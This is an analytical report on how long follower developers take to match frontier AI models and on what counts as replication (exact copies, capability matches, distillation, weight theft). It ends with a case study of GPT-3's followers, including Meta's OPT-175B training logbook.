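# Replicating frontier AI systems: how long followers take, and whether the work is engineering or science

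## What a follower has to reproduce

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, programs that write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, and when one reaches a new level of capability, others usually reach it within months or a few years. In this report, the leader is the first developer to reach a given level, a follower is any developer that reaches it later, and the lag is the time between the two. The lag depends on what the follower has to do. It may only have to carry out a design that the whole field knows, or it may have to find out for itself what the leader has kept secret.

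Anthropic, a US developer, created such a situation in 2026 when its Project Glasswing programme gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme, reports that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. On another test it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5, the strongest model from its US rival OpenAI, and 38.1 for Anthropic's best publicly available model. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

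Rivals knew roughly what they had to match. Anthropic had trained a large language model, in all likelihood of the same basic design as theirs, at great expense and with familiar kinds of methods. Rivals didn't have the model itself or the details of how Anthropic made it. To see how much work that left them, readers need to know how developers make these models.

### How developers build a large language model

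A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates which other tokens are relevant to the current one and mixes in information from them, so that the numbers for "it" include information about the noun that "it" stands for. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every possible next token.

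All this is useless until developers find good values for the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes the work in stages. Developers gather text, much of it from the web, and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful material and adjusting the balance of topics. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Researchers call the average error the loss. Repeating this step over trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

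Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers repeatedly test the model and adjust the post-training until they are satisfied with the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from larger pretraining runs alone. A follower that has mastered pretraining therefore still has much of the work to do.

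This account leaves out most of the computing. Before the final run, which produces the released model, developers try ideas on small models, check whether those ideas still work on larger ones, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, notes that people in the field often call the experiments that prepare a final run "derisking runs". In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, over slightly later periods, the shares were 22.6% (MiniMax, out of $141 million) and 12.3% (Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, out of $216 million).

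If most of the leader's spending went on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer could in principle skip that exploration and pay only for the final run. Denain and Wu make this point, and MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits it, but Z.ai's share does not. Both companies were behind the frontier, yet both used most of their research computing for something other than final runs. We cannot tell from these figures how much exploration a follower can avoid, because they cover only three companies and have wide error margins, but they are evidence against the idea that it can avoid nearly all of it.

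### Training compute, scaling laws and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (an addition or multiplication, say). For an ordinary transformer a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To turn this into money, Denain and Wu use the formula

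cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They take the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Suppose the developer achieves 25% of the peak and pays $2 an hour for each chip. The run then takes about 6.7 million chip-hours and costs $13.5 million. On 10,000 chips it lasts four weeks. Denain and Wu allow for anything from 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and from $1.50 to $3 an hour, and across those ranges the same run costs between $7 million and $34 million. A team that keeps its chips busy can thus train the same model for less than half of what a clumsy team pays at the same price.

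Scaling laws, which researchers fitted to many training runs, describe how a model's loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, parameters and data grow together. In the simplest form, the loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a small positive number. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times more compute again. Steady progress by this route therefore requires multiplying compute repeatedly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern.

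Scaling curves help a follower because they make the loss from a large training run roughly predictable, but customers buy a model for its abilities, which are harder to predict. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic or unscrambling words, have appeared suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how to interpret this. A follower with the leader's compute can expect a similar loss but can't be sure of matching the leader's skill at, for example, breaking into software.

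Compute also goes further as methods improve. In 2022 a DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and that a smaller model trained on more text performed better for the same compute. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the same year, estimated that this reduced the compute needed to match GPT-3 by roughly a factor of three. Effective compute accounts for such gains by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the methods. If a follower's methods are three times as efficient as those behind the run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP above, it needs only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same performance, and its cost falls from $13.5 million to $4.5 million. If it still uses the full 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its effective compute is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the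 older methods.

A single multiplier is a simplification, because some improvements, including the transformer, save proportionally more in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes this. Estimates for real models are also uncertain. The same essay puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's o1, which R1 equalled on a number of benchmarks, at 4 × 10²⁵. The essay describes its figure for o1 as a speculative guess, so the tenfold gain in efficiency that these estimates suggest is uncertain.

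### The inputs, and which of them are public

Compute is the input a follower can most plainly buy, if it has the money and the chips are for sale to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest companies' total compute budgets are far larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Outsiders seldom learn how much compute went into a given model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their main models. Only IBM and Writer, neither of them a leader in capability, disclosed the compute used for the final training run.

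Much of the raw text for training is on the open web. Rethink Priorities estimated that assembling GPT-3's unprocessed training text cost about $660,000, a small sum compared with the cost of computing. Selecting, cleaning and mixing the text can cost much more. IBM told Wan and colleagues that it spent about $10 million on Granite 3 8B, a small model, including $4 million on processing data. Developers also license text, commission people to write it and generate it with other models, but they disclose little about any of this. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their training data and offered no access to it. Wan and colleagues observe that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to keep quiet.

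The design and the training recipe are partly public. Any engineer can look up the transformer, and the research literature describes the general idea of each training stage. The recipe is the long list of particular choices: how many layers, which data in which order, how fast to adjust the weights, which tasks to use in reinforcement learning and how to score them. Wan and colleagues gave Google and OpenAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most developers that let people download their models did far better on this. Of the 13 developers assessed, only about half described the stages and objectives of training, fewer than in earlier editions of the assessment.

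A follower also needs software for training. No single chip can hold or train a large model, so engineers have to divide the weights and data among thousands of chips, keep the chips synchronized and restart the run when some fail. Good open-source tools exist for this, and Rethink Priorities counted their release among the main things that sped up development of models like GPT-3. But IBM was the only company in the index to publish code that outsiders could use to train its model. Reinforcement learning requires additional software to simulate settings where the model can attempt tasks and to judge the results.

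A follower also needs people who can run all this and work out why a training run has gone wrong. Rethink Priorities judged that the core team for a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of parameters, including debugging them. Money could partly make up for a lack of experience, and vice versa. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, replicating GPT-3 would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had in 2022. With $10 million, about four people with two years of experience between them would have been enough, because they could afford failed runs and wasted chip time. Papers and code contain some of what such people know, but they learned the rest only by doing the work.

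Across its cases, Rethink Priorities ranked compute as the main obstacle and expertise second, and found that neither data nor ideas delayed followers much. That ranking dates from a time when the leading laboratories still published most of their methods, and they have since become more secretive. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from a change in the questions. Ideas and data could well be bigger obstacles today than they were for GPT-3.

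### Open and closed weights

Training produces a model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without having trained anything. Developers therefore choose how much access to give. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers use the model through a chat page or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted further, to selected firms. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them privately and train them further. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released open-weight models, as have Meta and, since August 2025, OpenAI, with its smaller gpt-oss models. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back.

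Most developers who publish a model's weights hold back the training code and data, so their models are open-weight but not open-source, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A company that downloads DeepSeek-R1 gets a working model and can see its exact architecture, but doesn't get the text DeepSeek trained it on or the record of what DeepSeek tried and dropped. It would need its own version of both to make the next model from scratch.

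### Why the length of the lag matters

Using a model costs far less than making one. Anderljung and colleagues concluded in 2023 that many more people can misuse a dangerous capability than could create it, so much depends on how soon someone reproduces the model and releases it. They wrote that other developers then commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. Epoch AI, looking back on 2025, expected frontier capabilities to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which limits what a regulator can achieve by supervising the leaders alone. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the scores of closed models, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The later figures are shorter, but each source measured something different, so the numbers do not form a trend.

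The lag helps a forecaster estimate how many actors will have a capability by a given date, and how long the leader has before they do. That time was valuable in Project Glasswing, because the selected firms could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software while attackers had no equal tool. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found two Chinese models performing on cyber tasks like US models from four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, the defenders had about half a year. The leader can also use this time to test its system for dangers, or to earn back its costs before cheaper rivals arrive.

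Epoch AI observes that a company that understood a closed model's methods on the day of its release would still have to train its own model, and gives three months as a plausible length for that run. A lag of 93 days leaves almost no time for anything else. A follower that fast either already had most of the method, and perhaps a run under way, when the leader announced its model, or found a way to avoid a full new run.

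## What counts as replicating an AI system

People use "replicate" for different achievements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the journalist Lily Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that his company would study the mysteries of GPT-4 while replicating it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so Liang presumably meant building a model about as good, not an identical one. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* uses the word for training small models on the answers of large ones. How long replication takes, and whether it needs new science, depends on which of these the speaker means.

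### Five kinds of replication

Exact replication means training a new model from random weights, using the same design, until it performs almost the same as the original. The follower has to know the design, which was easy in the days of GPT-3. In every case that Rethink Priorities studied, the developers had published the architecture and training details. Google and OpenAI now keep theirs secret, and a rival that happened to use the exact design of a closed model could not know that it had done so.

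A follower achieves a capability match when its model reaches the same measured performance as the original, whatever design or method the follower uses. Outsiders can check this by giving both models the same tests, without knowing how either company built its model.

Reimplementation means working out and rebuilding a method whose details the leader did not publish. DeepSeek had to do this for R1 because OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1. The follower is copying a method, so it can succeed even if its model is weaker. For example, a university group that works out how to train a small model to reason in steps has reimplemented the method, even if the leader's much larger model still performs better.

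In distillation, the follower trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) credits the technique to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In the strict sense, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the next token x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training adjusts the student to reduce

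−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. The student then learns the right answer and also which mistake is the likeliest. A follower with ordinary customer access to a closed model mostly gets only text, in this case the word "Canberra". Training on that text is "hard" distillation, and it is what most people now mean by the term. *Extracting alignment data in open models* adds a complication: a teacher can sometimes recite its own training data, so a student may pick up some of the leader's data along with its answers.

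Lastly, a follower can obtain the weights themselves, by downloading them with the developer's permission or by stealing them. The copy performs exactly like the original. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of GPT-3 take up about 350 gigabytes, which can be transferred in about 47 minutes at one gigabit per second.

### Ben Cottier's definitions

Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities case studies in 2022, needed definitions strict enough to put dates on. He was studying diffusion, by which he meant that one actor acquires something another already has, such as a trained model, code, a dataset or an insight about algorithms. He defined four ways in which this can happen:

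- **Replication**: someone trains a model from random initialization, with an architecture identical to that of an existing model, and its performance differs from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks.
- **Incremental research**: researchers make a relatively small change to an existing method and produce something comparable or better in the process.
- **Multiple discovery**: two actors independently arrive at the same idea or result.
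- **Open publication**: the original authors make the thing publicly available, or someone else does so with their permission.

Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered so far.

His definition of replication excludes any model with a different architecture, however similar its abilities. Read literally, it even excludes a model with the same architecture that is clearly better than the original. These exclusions affect how long replication appears to take. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, after seven months, but the first successful replication under his definition, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. The definition also doesn't cover followers who have to discover the design for themselves, which is the usual position of anyone trying to match a closed model today.

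The 2% threshold is a weak point, and Cottier calls it somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B only just met it, with accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on average over 14 benchmarks. Cottier chose the figure partly because Meta's researchers had described their model as comparable to GPT-3, so the standard depended partly on the case he wanted to classify. If he had chosen 1%, he would have found no replication of GPT-3. Averages can also hide large differences. A model that scored 12 points higher than the original on seven tests and 12 points lower on seven others would match it on average, but nobody would call it a replica. Two points also mean more near the top of the scale, where a fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of errors.

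Still, the narrow definition is useful because it holds the design fixed, which shows what a follower needs besides ideas. Cottier also used models outside this definition, those that came out of incremental research, as evidence of who could have replicated GPT-3 had they wanted to.

### Two questions that sort the cases

These categories describe what a follower did, but give less information about what it is capable of. Two further questions help assess that. The independence question is whether the follower could have built the system if the leader's had never existed. The next-model question is whether it could now build the next system unaided.

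No developer is independent of the whole field. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-3 on Google's transformer. The independence question is therefore whether a follower could have built its system without the leader's particular system, and often it could have, but later. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, about six months would have passed before anyone else discovered either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities. His 90% confidence interval was one to 18 months. On that estimate, the papers saved the best-placed followers some time, but those followers could have built such a model without them.

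Leaders and followers can also switch roles. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the US company Thinking Machines used other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If so, Inkling in its present form depended on a Chinese model, though Thinking Machines might have been able to find the data elsewhere.

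Repeating a training run doesn't show that a developer can build the next model. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, but Stratechery, a technology newsletter, quotes the company's warning that this covers only the official run. A newcomer with the full recipe might repeat the run for a similar sum. It would then have a model like V3 without having done the experiments DeepSeek used to choose the design, and it would need experiments like those for the next model.

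Liang drew this distinction himself in the 2023 interview. He said a company that only wanted to replicate could use public papers and code to train a model in a few tries, at very low cost, while research required many experiments, more computing power and stronger staff. A year later, in an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, he said that people put the gap between Chinese and US AI at one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. Liang had reason to say so, since he presented DeepSeek as the Chinese company that did original work, but his point holds regardless, because a follower can stay six months behind for years and never be able to lead.

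"Unaided" has to mean without the next leader's weights, outputs or unpublished methods, but it can't exclude published papers, since everyone reads them. Even by this definition, whether a team can replicate a system unaided changes with practice. A team that completes an exact replication gains experience debugging a large training run, which it wouldn't get from downloading the weights.

### Hard cases

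Under Cottier's definition, a follower whose model has a different architecture has not replicated the leader's model, even if it beats that model on every test, which is harder. The follower has still matched the leader's capability and could probably build the next model too. The exception is a follower that makes up for weaker methods with more chips. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed four times the computing power of the world's best, twice as much because of their model structures and training, and double that because they used data less efficiently. Such a developer could equal the leader's scores by using four times the compute. If both then scaled up as far as their money allowed, the follower would fall behind again unless it had much more money than the leader.

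Cottier's definition does not mention data, so a model with the same design but different training data counts as a replica if its scores are close enough. If the leader trained mostly on English text and the follower, with the same architecture and compute, trained mostly on Chinese, the follower would fail to meet the definition on English tests and might well overtake the original on Chinese ones. Its engineers would have solved the same problems as the leader's, so when the purpose is to judge what the follower can do, the language of the test should not determine whether its model counts as a replica.

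If a model ties the original on three benchmarks but trails it by 15 points on eleven others, it is almost 12 points behind on average across all 14. Anyone who reports only the three will announce a capability match. The model may be a specialist, or its developer may have trained it with those three tests in mind. A claim to have matched the leader therefore means little without the list of tests, and it is more convincing if someone else chose the tests after the follower had finished training.

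It is harder to say whether a small model trained on a large one's answers counts as a replication. The follower could not have built it first, because the training answers come from the large model. How much of the large model's ability the small one acquires depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, trained on solutions by Gemini, Claude and GPT models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its accuracy rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained on questions and final answers alone. On MATH, which has harder problems, it reached between 12% and 16% with the frontier models' solutions and 11% with final answers alone.

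A student model can get the right answers without working the way its teacher does. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that students of DeepSeek-R1 matched its overall spread of effort, but their effort on particular problems correlated only weakly with R1's (0.32). They wrote about 2.44 times as much as they had before learning from R1, whether the problem was easy or hard. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a programming model that learned from records of its work. The student used all the same types of action but only about a fifth of its teacher's patterns of tool use, and that share was nearly the same when it succeeded as when it failed. These are small studies of particular students, but they suggest that a matching score is poor evidence that the follower has acquired whatever produced the score in the leader's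 model.

Two claims about distillation that seem to conflict can both be true if it is a fast way to get part of a leading model's capabilities. Anthropic, which accuses Chinese companies of distilling its models, wrote on its blog that competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, Computer Weekly reports. The NSA, CISA and FBI also claim much shorter development times in their joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) by Chinese companies. But the Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

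A stolen copy is the reverse case. It matches the original on every test, but the thief would answer no to both sorting questions. The theft would still matter to the firms in Project Glasswing, because an attacker with the weights of Claude Mythos Preview could search for software flaws as well as they can. The thief could also train the model further, or use it as a teacher for another model, with access to all its output probabilities.

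### How the definition changes the answers

The table sets out what each kind of replication implies for the two main questions, how long it takes and whether it is science.

| Kind | What mostly determines the time | How much the follower has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replication | Getting chips and skilled staff, then a full training run | Little, because it knows the design |
| Capability match | The quickest route open to the follower | Anything from nothing to a new method |
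| Reimplementation | Experiments to find the missing details | Some, though the leader has shown that the method works |
| Distillation | Collecting outputs, then training the student | Little about how to build the teacher |
| Obtaining the weights | Gaining access | Nothing |

Some disagreements about replication are therefore about definitions. A person who says that replication is mere engineering is almost certainly right about exact replication, but only because the definition assumes that the follower has the design. The same claim about reimplementation could be false, and settling it takes evidence. The length of the lag also depends on the definition. For GPT-3, 7 months and 23 months are both correct, and a regulator would choose between them according to the concern. If the concern is misuse, the lag should end when anyone else has the capability, whether they built it, distilled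 it or stole it. If the question is whether a follower could take the lead, a stolen copy should not count.

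## How GPT-3 was matched and copied, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper described the architecture, the training process and the main settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code, and it sold access to the model through an API. Anyone who wanted their own version had to train it themselves, with the paper as a guide. About a dozen organisations did so, or came close, over roughly the next two years. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities describe how they did it, making GPT-3 the best-documented case of followers catching up with a leading language model.

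Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Most of his figures are estimates with a 90% interval, a range he was 90% sure contained the true value, and many of these ranges span a factor of ten. Cottier warns on the front sheet of his database that it is incomplete and that his sources are not always the most reliable.

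### Who followed, and when

The table lists the main followers by Cottier's estimate of when each model finished training, with his judgement of how it compared with GPT-3.

| Finished training | Model | Developer | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Gopher | DeepMind | Better |
| May 2021 | HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | Possibly as good |
| June 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | Similar |
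| July 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Better |
| July 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| September 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| November 2021 | PaLM | Google Research | Much better |
| January 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | Worse |
| January 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta AI | Similar |
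| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | Similar |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Better |

Gopher came first, seven months after GPT-3's publication. It beat the previous best results, some of them GPT-3's, on 81% of the tasks that DeepMind compared. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3's publication, soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The seven months were the second half of a project that took about a year, so they don't show how long DeepMind would have needed if it had started only after GPT-3 was published.

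The seven-month count also starts too late. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months before it published. If he is right, OpenAI had its model at least 11 months before DeepMind had Gopher. DeepMind then delayed its paper by about nine months, until December 2021, so an outsider comparing announcement dates would have estimated DeepMind's lag at a year and a half.

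Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with such a company. AI21 Labs was near the low end of that funding range, having reportedly raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic. BigScience relied on the AI company Hugging Face and on a grant of computing time, worth about $3.4 million, from French state research agencies. Cottier could count only announced models, so a secret government project, for instance, would be missing.

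### Why the copy cost less than the original

Of these models, only OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B came from explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain in *OPT* that Meta wanted to give researchers a model of this kind to study, because the laboratories that had one did not share the weights. They took GPT-3's sizes and most of its settings from OpenAI's paper. Cottier compares the resources behind the two models below, with his 90% intervals in brackets.

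| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The figures for all computing are less reliable. Cottier got them by multiplying the cost of each final run by about three (with an interval of two to five), a factor he based on intuition and one expert's opinion. The figures are therefore not independent evidence that Meta needed fewer trials than OpenAI.

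Most of the fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, while Meta used the A100, which has more memory and a peak speed of 312 trillion. In 2022 the two chips cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' peak speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3. Together, the two differences gave Meta 5.6 times as much useful computing per chip-hour, which accounts for most of the sevenfold saving. However, Cottier doubts that all developers measure the share of peak speed in the same way.

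Better software helped Meta use its chips more efficiently. In 2021 Nvidia researchers published a method for splitting a large model across thousands of chips, and a program, Megatron-LM, that does this. Meta, EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and BigScience all used it. Sid Black, the main developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, found such tools frustrating and slow to extend but was glad to have them. Meta saved money partly by being late, because other companies had improved both the chips and the tools by the end of 2021.

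Cottier also asked how far money can replace skill. In his model, the compute budget for a copy of GPT-3 is

budget = K × Q × P × D ÷ U,

where Q is the training compute of the final run, P is the list price of one operation on a rented chip at full speed, D is the fraction of the list price that the developer actually pays, U is the share of peak speed it achieves, and K is its total compute divided by that of the final run. For GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q × P comes to about $0.8 million. A top laboratory might need only as much compute for trials as for the final run (K = 2), reach half of peak speed (U = 0.5) and own its chips, which Cottier treats as a 70% discount (D = 0.3). It would pay about $1 million. A less experienced team might use five times the compute of the final run, reach 30% of peak speed and rent chips at a 37% discount, and it would pay about $8.6 million.

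These calculations underlie the two budgets described earlier, $2 million for a top laboratory and $10 million for a small, less experienced team. Cottier's intervals for the budgets are wide ($0.5–5 million and $3–30 million), and he was 70% confident in the broad conclusion. He calls the product of the three factors a "talent factor", but one of them, the price of chips, depends more on wealth than on talent. In the example, the experienced team's skill cuts the cost to about a quarter, through fewer trials and faster training, and owning the chips halves it again.

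### Two months of restarts

Meta published its engineers' daily notes along with OPT-175B to make it easier for other researchers to build on its work, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The 114-page logbook covers 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. A technical note titled *OPT-175B* compares those dates with the amount of arithmetic the run required. At the best speed Meta reported, its thousand or so chips could have finished in about 33 days, but the run took 56 days by one account and 63 by another. At that speed, training would have been under way for only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share was probably higher, since chips seldom keep up their best speed.

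Broken hardware caused many of the stoppages. Zhang and colleagues report that engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and estimate that the software restarted it automatically at least 70 more times, for a total of nearly two restarts a day. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them from service and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. They replaced more than 100 machines over the course of the run.

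The other recurring problem was divergence, in which the loss shoots up and the model starts to lose what it has learned. The team usually responded by going back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A run can start to go wrong before its loss rises, so they chose the checkpoint carefully, using two other measurements. One was the size of the outputs of the network's last layer, which should not grow without limit. The other was the loss scale, a factor by which the software multiplies the loss so that very small numbers don't become zero when rounded to 16 bits. Divergence tended to coincide with this factor crashing towards zero, so the engineers restarted from checkpoints where it was still at least 1.

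The team also limited the size of each step more strictly, which helped early in training. They switched to a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall and switched back. Resetting the loss scale sometimes rescued the run, but not always. A newer version of Megatron made training steadier and faster. The team also left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because they made training more erratic in trials with a model of 1.3 billion parameters.

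None of these remedies was new. But Meta could not have learned from OpenAI's paper which one to use on a given night in December, and trials on small models were only a partial guide. The abstract of a talk on OPT-175B at the engineering conference @Scale lists the limits of applying results from small experiments to larger models among its main topics. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* add that the team had no time to search widely for good settings at full scale. The engineers abandoned one full-scale attempt, run 11, when their monitoring showed serious problems, and started over with run 12. According to *Lessons from OPT logbook*, Meta also fell back on an old, simple function inside the network's layers because it could not get a newer one to work with low-precision numbers.

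BigScience had a similar experience with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that it trained on 384 A100 chips for three and a half months. The loss spiked often. The team added a step that keeps the numbers representing each token within a stable range, and saved checkpoints regularly so that it would lose little work if the run failed. It had also practised in 2021 on a model with 108 billion parameters, and ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the public logbooks from those experiments. Stas Bekman, who seems to have contributed most to BLOOM's development, told Cottier that a few dozen people worked on the model's design but probably only three on the engineering. The project therefore depended heavily on a few people who could keep such a run going.

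### What slowed the followers

Cottier ranked compute as a bigger obstacle than expertise, partly because it cost more. He estimated that an average project of this kind spent $1.7 million on salaries and 16 times as much on total compute, with an interval of three to 81 times. But salaries are a poor measure of how scarce people are, because they leave out the cost of finding and attracting someone who has already trained a model with billions of parameters, and few people had done so in 2022. About 40% of the members of the teams he studied worked on training infrastructure.

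Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks that before GPT-3 they did not know how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models would improve as they were made larger. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether they would have made it a priority.

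For such followers, the most valuable thing OpenAI released was the news that the model worked. Cottier's best guess is that knowing GPT-3 existed brought forward both DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. He gives the same figures for how much later others would have made the discovery themselves. He couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the paper, from inside information or from the excitement that followed. The effect matters to anyone who hopes to slow followers through secrecy, because a company that sells access to a model reveals that it works even if it publishes nothing about it.

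Technical details saved followers less. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all of a model's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, saves a follower 8% of the total compute, with an interval of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier's summary estimates that this saved one month, while a longer post in the same series estimates two weeks, so these estimates are rough.

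He also estimated how long followers were delayed when leaders withheld code and data. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months (one to six months) and Meta by about two weeks (one to six weeks). The lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks. The same secrecy delayed a group of mostly part-time volunteers much more than a large company that could write the code itself.

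Followers could also use what other followers had published, a process that Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. Datasets, smaller models, software and descriptions of methods spread first, and each makes the model itself easier to build. EleutherAI found no public dataset of the right size, so it assembled and released the Pile, part of which Meta then used to train OPT-175B. Nvidia released Megatron-LM but not the model it had trained with it, which made commercial sense for a company that sells chips to people who train models. Meta released its code and logbook, and gave approved researchers the weights. By late July 2022, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), Meta had granted access to 668 organisations and individuals in 49 countries, far more than had trained such a model themselves. A leader can't stop this kind of cascade by withholding its own weights and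 code, because most of the useful pieces come from others.

### Difficulty or lack of interest

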